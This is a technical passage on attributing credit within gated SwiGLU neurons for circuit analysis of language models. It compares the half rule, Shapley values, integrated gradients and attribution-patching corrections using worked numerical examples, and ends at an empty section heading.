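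Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to explain a network's output F by its input features. The method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the actual input x in a straight line and adds up the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

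By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the shares add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

Other paths from x′ to x also conserve the total. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric variables alike. The Shapley value can also be symmetric because it averages over many paths, each of which switches the variables on one at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that every such uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

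Both methods have implementation invariance, which means that their scores don't depend on how the function is written. The grouping of factors in σ(g) × g × u therefore doesn't affect a Shapley value or an integrated gradient, unless the researcher freezes the sigmoid first. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that lack implementation invariance.

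### Why the three rules agree on a frozen neuron

Suppose σ(g) keeps its value on the prompt, s, in every coalition and at every point on the path, and the baseline is zero. The activation for a coalition S is then

v(S) = s × (Σ gᵢ) × (Σ uⱼ)

with both sums running over the sources in S. Multiplying out gives a self term s gᵢuᵢ for each source present, and a cross term s(gᵢuⱼ + gⱼuᵢ) for each pair present.

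By additivity, we can treat each term as a separate game. A self term depends on source i alone, so i gets all of it. A cross term is zero unless both i and j are present, so the two are symmetric and each gets half. The Shapley value of source i is

s gᵢuᵢ + ½ Σ_{j≠i} s(gᵢuⱼ + gⱼuᵢ) = ½ (u s gᵢ + s g uᵢ)

Since s × g is the gate branch a, this is exactly the half rule.

At point α on the integrated gradients path, the readings are αg and αu. Multiplying the gradient at that point by source i's full input gives α(u s gᵢ + s g uᵢ). The average of α between 0 and 1 is one half, so integrated gradients gives source i a share of ½(u s gᵢ + s g uᵢ), the same as its Shapley value.

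Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, showed that the Shapley and straight-line methods agree exactly when the function is a multilinear part, in which no variable appears to a power above one, plus a sum of functions of one variable each. A single frozen neuron meets this condition when each source is scaled by its own variable from 0 to 1, because the cross terms are multilinear in these variables and each self term depends on only one of them.

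The half rule, the Shapley value and integrated gradients generally don't all agree across two gated layers, even with every sigmoid frozen. Suppose a lower neuron multiplies A by C, and an upper neuron multiplies the result by B. The Shapley value and integrated gradients give each of the three sources a third of the credit, while the half rule gives B a half and the other two a quarter each. If both inputs to the lower neuron come from A instead, the upper activation is proportional to A²B. The half rule and the Shapley value then split the credit equally between A and B, while integrated gradients gives A two thirds. The proof therefore justifies the half rule for one neuron, but not for a whole model.

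### With SiLU left intact

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 4.84 | 0.44 |
| Shapley value, sources as players | 4.34 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.19 | 0.09 |
| Drop in h without the source | 5.82 | 2.43 |

All three rules still rank A first, but B's share varies tenfold. The Shapley value gives B a higher value because it evaluates the real neuron with B alone, where the activation is −0.54 instead of the −1.76 that the frozen sigmoid implies.

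Integrated gradients shifts the attribution the other way because it gives the gate branch more than half the credit. Along the path, the gate reading is 2α and the linear reading is 3α, and the integral assigns 2.94 (56%) to the gate branch and 2.34 (44%) to the linear branch. A supplies one and a half times the gate reading, so the gate branch's larger share increases A's attribution.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, explain the tilt. The Shapley value divides any pure interaction equally among the variables involved, whereas integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the Shapley value credits each variable with half, and integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101, which they find much more equitable. Near zero, SiLU(g) is approximately g/2 + g²/4, so the expansion of the neuron's activation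 begins with gu/2 + g²u/4. In the worked neuron, these two terms are 3 each. Integrated gradients gives the gate branch half of the first and two thirds of the second. The remaining terms reduce the total to 5.285 and the gate's portion to 56%.

That is about as large as the gate's share gets for positive gate readings, and it returns to 50% for very large ones. The share varies more for negative readings. At g = −2, the gate branch gets 8% of the activation. At g = −5, it gets −367% and the linear branch gets 467%, because the path passes through the dip in SiLU before reaching the flat part of the curve.

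The two methods differ more clearly in the earlier variant of the worked neuron, where B adds −5 to the gate reading and h is −0.715. Integrated gradients assigns −0.13 to A and −0.58 to B, matching the signs of their real effects. The Shapley values are 1.10 for A and −1.82 for B. A lowers the activation slightly when B is present but would raise it by 2.86 if B were absent, and A's Shapley value is positive because it averages these two effects.

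The axioms that distinguish the methods don't settle the choice either. According to *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021), the version of the Shapley value used here satisfies demand monotonicity: if a function never falls as a variable rises, raising that variable never lowers its share. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality instead, so when only the sum of the inputs matters, shares are proportional to the inputs. For a neuron with identical gate and up weights, where A adds 2 to each reading and B adds 1, integrated gradients gives A exactly two thirds of the activation, 5.72 out of 8.57, and the Shapley value gives it 5.68. The two methods differ much more on the minimum of two inputs, where Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one method's answer.

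### A switch and the thing it switches

The equal split comes from symmetry, and it isn't obvious that a switch and its content should get equal credit. In the branch game, each order of arrival corresponds to a rule from an earlier section. When the gate reading comes first, the linear reading gets all the credit, as it does when the gate is frozen. The opposite order matches freezing the linear branch. Putting a weight of p on the linear branch is equivalent to using the gate-first order with probability p.

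Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for multilinear functions, every method satisfying additivity, a strengthened dummy axiom and conditional nonnegativity is a mixture of such orders. Conditional nonnegativity means that if the function never falls as a variable rises, that variable can't get a negative share for rising. This rules out p = 2, which conservation alone allowed, but permits any p from 0 to 1. The mixture may differ from neuron to neuron unless symmetry is also required, which fixes p at one half.

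*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom so that known causal relationships can determine which orders count. This doesn't help much here, because the model computes the gate and linear readings in parallel from the same input and neither causes the other.

The Shapley value doesn't always split credit equally between the gate and the linear branch, though. In the original GLU, whose gate is a plain sigmoid, a gate reading of zero still multiplies the linear reading by 0.5. With a gate reading of 2 and a linear reading of 3, the neuron's activation is 2.64. The linear reading produces 1.5 by itself, so the linear branch gets 78% of the credit. The split is equal in SwiGLU because a gate reading of zero makes the activation zero, so it depends on the choice of zero as the baseline.

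### Zero or the mean

A zero baseline is convenient because the activation there is zero, so the shares add up to h itself. But an attention head may never output zero on real text, and researchers often use a component's average output to represent its absence instead. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn warn that if nothing represents absence well, methods of this kind may be unsuitable.

Suppose A adds, on average over many prompts, 2 to the gate reading and 1 to the linear reading, while B adds −2 and 1. The mean readings are then 0 and 2. The activation at this baseline is SiLU(0) × 2 = 0, so the amount to explain is still 5.285.

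| Method | Baseline | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Zero | 4.34 | 0.94 |
| Shapley value | Mean | 2.28 | 3.01 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | 5.19 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | 2.25 | 3.03 |

Changing the baseline reverses the ranking under both methods, and it affects the result far more than changing the method does. B still lowers the gate reading on this prompt, but by less than usual, so its attribution is higher when measured against the mean.

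The baseline also changes the split between the branches. Let g′ and u′ be the baseline readings. With the sigmoid frozen, Sun and Sundararajan's formula for a product of two factors gives the gate branch s × (g − g′) × (u + u′)/2. Each reading's change is multiplied by the average of the other reading's baseline and final values. With a zero baseline, this average is half the final value, which gives the half rule. With the mean baseline above, the gate branch gets 4.40 and the linear branch 0.88, or 83% and 17%.

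A third option is to draw baselines from a set of real prompts and average the resulting shares. Sundararajan and Najmi describe this method, and *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which computes Shapley values for products, uses it because it preserves the dependence among the absent features. In a gated neuron, the results can differ from those of a single mean baseline because the gate and linear readings may be correlated across prompts. The average activation then differs from the activation at the average readings.

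### Inputs the model never sees

The Shapley value requires computing the neuron's output for B alone, but no real prompt may ever produce a residual stream containing only B. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar combinations distort Shapley values computed on deep networks. A single neuron's output can be computed exactly for any input, so the doubt is whether its output for B alone is relevant, since the weights were trained on combinations that do occur.

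Integrated gradients has a similar problem in a transformer. RMSNorm rescales every input to roughly the same length before applying its learned weights, so an MLP layer never receives a real input shrunk to half its size. Researchers can still evaluate such inputs by freezing the scale. Recomputing the scale at each point is worse with a zero baseline, because normalisation undoes the shrinking almost everywhere on the path. If the root mean square of x is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁵, the normalised input reaches 95% of its final size within the first 1% of the path, so ten evenly spaced steps would miss nearly all of the change.

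One could avoid unfamiliar inputs by using conditional expectations, which average only over real data that match the sources present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this method can credit a feature the function ignores. In their example, the output is y², but a second feature x gets half of the credit because it is correlated with y. They also show that if each feature's value is unique in the data, any one value identifies the example and all features get equal shares. The outputs of attention heads and neurons are continuous, so their values would almost always be unique.

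### Reporting the interaction separately

Instead of dividing the cross terms, a researcher can report them. The Shapley–Taylor index of order two gives each source the value it produces alone, and each pair a separate interaction score. With only two sources, the interaction is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

For the worked neuron with SiLU intact, the values would be 2.86 for A, −0.54 for B and 2.96 for the interaction. With the sigmoid frozen, they would be 2.64, −1.76 and 4.40, where 4.40 is the sum of the two mixed entries in the pair table. Unlike the table, the index doesn't show which source gates which.

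The index does distinguish the two earlier neurons that both scored 2 and 2. It gives each source 0 and their interaction 4 in the neuron where each source feeds only one reading, and gives each source 1 and their interaction 2 in the neuron where both sources feed both readings.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proves that the index is the only one to satisfy its five axioms, including efficiency. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the older Shapley interaction index no longer satisfies efficiency once it includes pairs. For the worked neuron, the older index would give the two Shapley values plus the same interaction, which total 8.25.

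Integrated Hessians is a counterpart to integrated gradients that uses second derivatives. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object that it assigns part of a pure interaction to the individual variables. For a plain product of two inputs, it assigns half of the value to the interaction and a quarter to each input separately, although neither input has any effect alone. They propose a corrected version that assigns the whole interaction to the pair.

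With more than two sources, a neuron whose sigmoid is frozen still has no interactions beyond pairs, so the order-two index is exact. With SiLU intact, every source changes the sigmoid that multiplies all the others, which creates interactions among three or more sources. The index divides each of these equally among the pairs in its group, so a pair's score can include effects that need a third source.

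### Integrated gradients inside the model

Integrated gradients was designed for a network's inputs. Arora and colleagues compare three ways of extending it to an internal component y, such as a neuron. The three methods differ in which quantity they vary along the path.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance, which moves the network's input from the baseline to its actual value. At each small step, it multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to y by the change in y. IG-inputs follows the same path, but averages the gradient along it and then multiplies by y's total change. IG-activations keeps the input fixed and moves y in a straight line from its baseline value to its value on the prompt.

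Treating the two branches of the neuron in the worked example as internal components shows the difference. The output is h, and the inputs are the two sources, scaled up from zero.

| Method | Gate branch a | Linear branch u | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.285 |
| IG-inputs | 2.64 | 2.34 | 4.99 |
| IG-activations | 5.285 | 5.285 | 10.57 |

Only conductance integrates through the gate, following SiLU's curve as the gate opens, and its total is exact. IG-inputs evaluates gradients along the same path but treats the gate branch as if it rose at a constant rate, so its total falls short by 0.30. The error can be larger for a whole gated neuron, whose activation halfway along the path is only 21% of its final value. IG-activations starts from the gate's final output, so it does not account for how the gate opened. It does account for the gates of later neurons, because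 changing y changes their inputs.

In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed how to compute conductance more efficiently. They proved that it equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the curved path that the layer's activations follow as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that the conductances of a hidden layer add up to the change in the output. This assumes that all information passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each MLP, so the sum must include the stream as a component too.

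Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested conductance in an image classifier with ungated units, using 100 images. The correlation with the effect of removing each unit was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They consider that test biased towards gradients because it removes units one at a time. When they trained a new classifier on the top five units ranked by each method, average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation.

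Arora and colleagues score neurons with IG-activations, using a formula that varies one component and sets nothing else by hand. The integral then equals the difference between its endpoints, so with enough steps the score is the exact effect of replacing that component with its baseline value, apart from the sign convention. For the edges into the worked neuron, with a zero baseline, this method gives A 5.82 and B 2.43, which add up to 8.25. Moving both sources together would restore the total of 5.285, with shares of 5.19 for A and 0.09 for B.

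## Attributing a difference between two prompts

The rules so far divide a value, such as the example neuron's activation of 5.285, among its sources. Circuit researchers more often want to know which sources account for a difference, such as the change in a neuron's activation between "The parents" and "The parent". Researchers can't determine the right shares of a value by experiment, so they judge a rule for dividing it by properties such as conservation. They can test a rule for explaining a difference by replacing a source's value on the first prompt with its value on the second and checking whether the activation changes as the rule predicted. A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

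### The cross term

Let a and u be the two branches on the first prompt, and let a′ = a + Δa and u′ = u + Δu be their values on the second. The activation changes by

a′ × u′ − a × u = u × Δa + a × Δu + Δa × Δu

The first term is the effect of changing only the gate branch, and the second is the effect of changing only the linear branch. The third is the cross term, which is zero unless both branches change. Attribution patching multiplies each change by a derivative taken on the first prompt, so it drops the cross term. It also replaces Δa with SiLU′(g) × Δg, which treats SiLU as a straight line.

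Attribution patching makes both errors when source A is removed from the worked neuron. The gate reading falls from 2 to −1 and the linear reading from 3 to 2. The gate term is −6.09, the linear term is −1.76 and the cross term is +2.03, which add up to the actual change of −5.82. Attribution patching predicts −11.58. It is off by 5.76, of which 2.03 comes from omitting the cross term and 3.73 from approximating the activation function with a straight line.

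Giving each branch half of the cross term leads to an exact formula:

Δh = Δa × (u + u′)/2 + Δu × (a + a′)/2

This is the Shapley value of the branch game with the second prompt as the baseline, and it works for changes of any size. When A disappears, it assigns −5.08 to the gate branch and −0.75 to the linear branch.

The last step is to divide each branch's part among the sources. Δu is already a sum of the sources' changes. For the gate branch, we can use the slope of the line between the two points on the SiLU curve, Δa/Δg. Source i then gets

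Δgᵢ × (Δa/Δg) × (u + u′)/2 + Δuᵢ × (a + a′)/2

and the shares add up to Δh. (If Δg is zero, the tangent slope takes the place of Δa/Δg.) The normalisation scale also differs between prompts, so freezing it at its first value gives the wrong readings for the second. Since a reading is a weighted sum times a scale, the same formula can split that product too.

### Three changes to one neuron

The table compares the usual rules on the neuron from the worked example when only one reading changes. "Secant" is the gradient with the sigmoid frozen, and the half rule gives half that value.

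| Change | Actual change in h | True gradient | Secant, not halved | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u from 3 to −3, with g = 2 | −10.57 | −10.57 | −10.57 | −5.28 |
| g from 2 to −4, with u = 3 | −5.50 | −19.63 | −15.85 | −7.93 |
| g from −4 to 2, with u = 3 | +5.50 | −0.95 | +0.32 | +0.16 |

Flipping the linear reading does not change the gate, so there is no cross term and h changes linearly. The full gradient therefore gives the exact change in h, even though the change is large, while the half rule gives only half of it.

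Closing the gate is harder to predict. The tangent slope at g = 2 is 1.09, and the gradient prediction extends this slope over six units. SiLU flattens out near zero, so the prediction is 3.6 times too large. The half rule comes closest, but only because halving happens to offset a slope that is too steep. The linear reading stays at 3, so the product gives no reason to halve. If the gate reading fell from 2 to 0 instead, the unhalved secant would be exact and the half rule would again give half the true change.

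Opening the gate reverses the experiment, so the actual change has the same size. But the rules now take their slope at g = −4, where SiLU is almost flat and slopes slightly downward, so the true gradient gives an estimate with the wrong sign. The half rule gives the right sign but only 3% of the change. Its estimate for closing the gate is 49 times its estimate for opening it, so the result depends heavily on which prompt the researcher calls the original.

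The two-prompt formula is exact in all three cases.

### When halving is right

In the exact formula, the coefficient for a change in the linear branch is (a + a′)/2. The half rule uses a/2, which is the same only if a′ is zero. Similarly, its coefficient for a change in the gate branch, u/2, is correct only if u′ is zero.

Both conditions hold when every source in this prompt is removed. The line between the two points on the SiLU curve then passes through the origin, so its slope is the secant slope σ(g). The half rule therefore gives the exact split of the change caused by removing the sources.

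Activation patching usually measures the effect of changing one source while leaving the others in place. If the two-prompt formula takes its values from the full second prompt, it accounts only for the effect of changing all the sources together.

For small changes, a′ is close to a, so the coefficient should be a, not a/2. If every source in the worked neuron grows by 1%, h rises by 0.119. The true gradient predicts a rise of 0.118, while the half rule predicts 0.053.

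If we freeze the sigmoid and multiply every source by t, where t is between 0 and 1, the activation becomes t²h, so it falls by (1 − t²)h. The unhalved secant estimate of this fall is 2(1 − t)h. The right correction factor is the ratio of the actual fall to this estimate, (1 + t)/2, which is one half at t = 0 and approaches 1 as t approaches 1. Halving gives the better estimate only when the change removes more than half of the input. If the sources that change feed only the linear branch, halving is wrong for every size of change.

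### Consequences for relevance patching

RelP multiplies the difference between two prompts by coefficients taken from the original prompt, applying the half rule at each gated product. These coefficients suit complete removal, but the differences are often partial. For example, in the indirect object identification (IOI) test that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used, the second prompt swaps two names and keeps every other token.

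The mismatch grows with depth. In the earlier example with a logit of 10, 5 comes directly from the embedding and 5 through a chain of three gated neurons. If the embedding shrinks by 1%, the logit falls by 0.44. The unhalved secant predicts a fall of 0.45, and the half rule predicts 0.10. If the embedding shrinks to zero, the logit falls by 10. The half rule predicts this exactly, but the unhalved secant predicts 45.

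RelP still agreed more closely with activation patching than attribution patching did, partly because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured agreement by Pearson correlation, which doesn't change when all the estimates are multiplied by the same factor. If each estimate were half of the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect. The correlation falls when the factor varies between components, which can happen when their routes to the output pass through different numbers of gated layers.

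The half rule also doesn't explain RelP's most striking result. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. GPT-2 has no gates, so this gain came from RelP's other rules.

RelP's scores are therefore safer for ranking components than for estimating effect sizes. A researcher who wants effect sizes could take the coefficients from both prompts, as in the two-prompt formula. This needs no extra forward passes because RelP already runs both prompts. However, the result would explain the joint change.

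### An overestimate without a gate

Syed and colleagues reported a twofold overestimate on the docstring task. It must have a different cause from the doubling at a gated layer, because their model had no MLPs.

Syed and colleagues gradually moved the most badly estimated edges from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The metric curved away from its initial slope, so a straight-line estimate from the clean end overshot. All the edges they plotted in an appendix came from the token and position embeddings. They suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

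The figure of two is doubtful in any case. It comes from the slope of a fitted line, 0.531. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two sets' spreads. The R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the real effects and the estimates had nearly the same spread. The slope is low mainly because the estimates were noisy. With a uniform doubling, the points would have stayed close to a line.

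### Closed gates and AtP\*

A failure similar to the one at a closed gate occurs in attention. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that attribution patching fails when the clean prompt puts a unit on a flat part of its activation function and the other prompt doesn't. Their main example is the softmax. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change to a query or key barely changes it, so the gradient is close to zero, but the other prompt's query may still change it a lot.

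AtP\* computes the change in attention weights exactly. It puts the second prompt's query or key into the attention calculation to find the new weights, then multiplies the change by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights, so only the rest of the model is linearised. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The same repair would work for a gate. Multiplying SiLU(g′) − SiLU(g) by u, instead of using the slope of SiLU, gives exactly −5.50 and +5.50 in the two gate cases above. Recomputing h from both patched readings is just as easy and also restores the cross term. The drawback is the number of calculations, because each source changes each later neuron's readings by a different amount. Kramár and colleagues had no reason to try this, because they tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, whose MLPs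 have no gates. They also used each neuron's output after the activation function as the node, so that patching a neuron wouldn't involve its own activation function.

Opening a gate is the more serious problem because of how they recommend using the estimates. They sort the components by estimated effect, then run activation patching on them from the top of the list. Patching exposes overestimates, so a neuron whose gate closes wastes only a little time. A neuron whose gate opens may be so far down the list that no one checks it. Checking everything isn't practical because Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

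AtP\* also addresses a second kind of missed component, one whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.10. A gate on the indirect route can cause errors far larger than 10%, as in the worked neuron.

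GradDrop counters this cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer's output at a time, estimating every component's effect each time, and averaging the absolute values. Blocking a layer on the indirect route breaks the cancellation. For a model with L layers, this takes L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons in Pythia 12B that attribution patching had missed most badly. It helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

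Even AtP\* can miss components, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components it did not rank near the top. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

### A second-order correction

A more general approach is to estimate the error and subtract it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

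½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. The program can compute the Hessian-vector product Hδ without building H by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. Zhang and Wang measured the total running time at about 2.8 times that of attribution patching.

For a plain product, this correction is exactly what attribution patching leaves out. The mixed second derivative of a × u is 1 and the others are zero, so ½ δᵀHδ equals Δa × Δu, and a bilinear neuron has no remainder. In a SwiGLU neuron, the correction only approximates the effect of SiLU's curve. When A disappears from the worked neuron, the correction improves the estimate from −11.58 to −7.63, but the actual change is −5.82.

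For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path between the two values into K equal steps and apply the correction on each. We can apply both versions to the three earlier cases:

| Change | Actual | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u from 3 to −3 | −10.57 | −10.57 | −10.57 | −10.57 |
| g from 2 to −4 | −5.50 | −19.63 | −16.93 | −5.47 |
| g from −4 to 2 | +5.50 | −0.95 | −2.72 | +5.41 |

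A single step barely reduces the error when the gate closes and increases it when the gate opens. At g = −4, SiLU slopes and bends downward, so its local shape doesn't reflect the later rise. Five steps nearly eliminate the error in both cases because some of them fall on the rising part of the curve.

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag unreliable estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the uncorrected estimate, and one of their recommended thresholds is 0.3. The score is 0.14 when the gate closes and 1.87 when it opens, so this threshold flags the opening gate, which is the more dangerous case. In Pythia 410M, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

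They tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, factual completion, and Greater-Than, where the model completes the year a war ended. For IOI they swapped names, and for the other two they replaced one token with a random one. The error below is the average over the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

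| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well on IOI in the gated models. In Pythia 410M, where the changes were unusually large, the error more than doubled with one step, but using five steps reversed that increase.

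Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. With 10 steps, the error on factual completion in Pythia 410M was still 64%. Too few steps could explain this, although on IOI in the same model, 35 steps did no better than 10 (errors of 18.5% and 17.3%). Some of the remaining error may therefore come from a mismatch between the estimates and the experiment used to check them, rather than from curvature.

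Zhang and Wang patched attention heads in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, where the effect of a patch passes through the gates of later layers. They also patched whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the correction reduced the median error from 45.6% to 15.7%. But they patched individual neurons only in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose MLPs have no gates, and they never changed a gate reading or a linear reading separately.

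### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the activation function of the patched neuron. They found that the curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%. If they are right, an exact treatment of each neuron's own gate would fix only a small part of the problem.

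That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the local correction it uses would fail even if all the curvature were local. The correction is ½ f″(z)δ², where z is the neuron's input and f its activation function. The chain rule requires multiplying this by the metric's derivative with respect to the neuron's output, which the formula leaves out. In the worked neuron, the corresponding factor would be u.

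Other results in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. The median error was 35.2% for patches to a neuron's input and 4.3% for patches to its output in Pythia 410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia 2.8B. Only the neuron's activation function lies between its input and output, so most of the error for these neurons appears to be local. This supports using h as the node when patching a gated neuron. Using h doesn't help with sources further back, because their effects still pass through the gate.

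Zhang and Wang report that, for attention heads in Pythia 410M, AtP\* had an error of 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for their correction. But they had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components that move to a different region of their activation function, whereas the original blocks gradients through one layer at a time.

### The cost of accuracy

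Integrated gradients can also use a path between the two prompts' values, and ten evenly spaced points are enough to give −5.50 and +5.50 for the two gate cases. The compute required depends on what changes along the path. Changing one component at a time isolates that component's effect, but it takes a forward and a backward pass per point for each component. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, 10 points require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

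Activation patching would give exact answers for the same heads in 1,024 forward passes. A correction therefore saves time only if one calculation covers all the components, which makes it hard to justify correcting them one at a time, for example with a Hessian-vector product for each head.

Moving all the components together does this and takes 10 forward and backward passes in total. For a plain product, it gives the two-prompt formula, with the cross term split equally. In an appendix, Zhang and Wang describe a similar shortcut that computes the corrections for every component with one Hessian-vector product. Each component's correction then includes half of its interaction with every other component that changed. Both shortcuts attribute the joint change rather than measuring the effect of a single patch.

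In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) take a different approach called Guided-AP, which they tested on MLP neurons in gated models. They allow 256 real patches per layer, which is less than 2% of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 9B. They sort the neurons into eight groups by estimated effect and use a small share of the patches on neurons chosen at random from these groups. They then use the median error in this sample to correct the estimate for every neuron they don't measure. They use the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

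The correction works because many neurons' errors on one prompt have the same sign. It reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma 2 9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3 14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3 32B, compared with using the same running time on the largest estimates alone. Taking the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates, instead of from a random sample, raised the error in eight of nine settings because those neurons don't represent the rest.

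In Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP also had lower errors than the Hessian-vector corrections and single-component integrated gradients at the settings tested. Whether it is faster than just checking the largest estimates depends on the task. To reach an error of 1% of the total effect on IOI, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while checking the largest estimates took 16.4. On subject–verb agreement, checking 32 neurons was enough and took 0.4 seconds, about a third of the time Guided-AP needed.

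## How the rule changes a circuit graph

A tracing program applies its rule at every gated neuron in a circuit graph, so the rule affects which nodes and edges remain in the graph.

### Node scores, edge weights and flow

Gradient times input scores the effect of each neuron t on the output m as S_t = v_t × ∂m/∂v_t. This score covers all paths from t to the output. Each edge from s to t gets the weight W = v_s × ∂v_t/∂v_s.

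An edge weight is in units of the target's activation, so it says nothing about how much the target matters to the output. Arora and colleagues convert it into a flow, the amount of the output that passes through the edge:

flow(s → t) = (W / v_t) × S_t

Dividing by v_t gives the flow the right sign even when a neuron with a negative activation raises the output. If v_t is −5, S_t is 2 and W is −4, the flow is +1.6, because s pushed the neuron in the direction that raised the output.

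Suppose the worked neuron has a score of 10. Each rule then gives different flows from its two sources:

| Rule | Flow from A | Flow from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 9.17 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Gate branch frozen | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Linear branch frozen | 15.00 | −5.00 | 10 |
| Secant, not halved | 18.33 | 1.67 | 20 |

If each edge covers only the direct route between two nodes, the chain rule ensures that the flows out of a neuron add up to its score under all of these rules, but the flows into it do so only if the rule conserves credit. Comparing the two sums at each neuron before any pruning is therefore an easy way to find a missing factor of one half in the code.

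The last step is to prune the graph. Arora and colleagues drop neurons whose contribution is below a set fraction of the output, and in a separate experiment they keep only the largest edges. Ameisen and colleagues use a cumulative threshold, keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, but the graph explains 20% less of the behaviour.

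### Three paths to one logit

A small graph shows how pruning can go wrong. Suppose three tokens contribute to a logit of 9. The first token's embedding contributes 4 directly, the second's contributes 3 through a gated neuron P, and the third's contributes 2 through gated neurons Q and then R. Both branches of each neuron take input only from the preceding node, and all sigmoids and normalisation scales are frozen.

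These are the half rule's scores. Without halving, credit doubles at each gated neuron, so the three paths score 4, 6 and 8. This reverses the ranking, and a threshold of 5 keeps the two paths that contribute least. That threshold is 28% of the unhalved total of 18. A threshold at the same percentage of the half rule's total is 2.5, which keeps the paths that score 4 and 3.

The flows along single edges show where the extra credit appears:

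| Edge | Half rule | Without halving |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 → logit | 4 | 4 |
| Token 2 → P | 3 | 6 |
| P → logit | 3 | 3 |
| Token 3 → Q | 2 | 8 |
| Q → R | 2 | 4 |
| R → logit | 2 | 2 |

Edges into the logit are correct under both rules because no gated product comes after them, but the error grows for edges closer to the input. Pruning edges instead of whole paths at a threshold of 5 leaves only the edges from token 2 to P and from token 3 to Q, neither of which reaches the logit. Arora and colleagues remove any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, which would empty this graph. With the half rule and a threshold of 2.5, the direct edge and the whole path through P remain.

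Ameisen and colleagues' pruning method would avoid this error. It takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the edges into each node to sum to 1. Omitting the halving doubles every edge into a neuron, but the rescaling would cancel the doubling, so the three tokens would get 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 with or without the halving. However, they designed the method for graphs without gated products, and it doesn't determine how to divide credit between the branches. For the worked neuron, A's rescaled edge would be 92% under the half rule, 33% with the gate frozen and 75% with the linear branch frozen.

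### What goes missing under each rule

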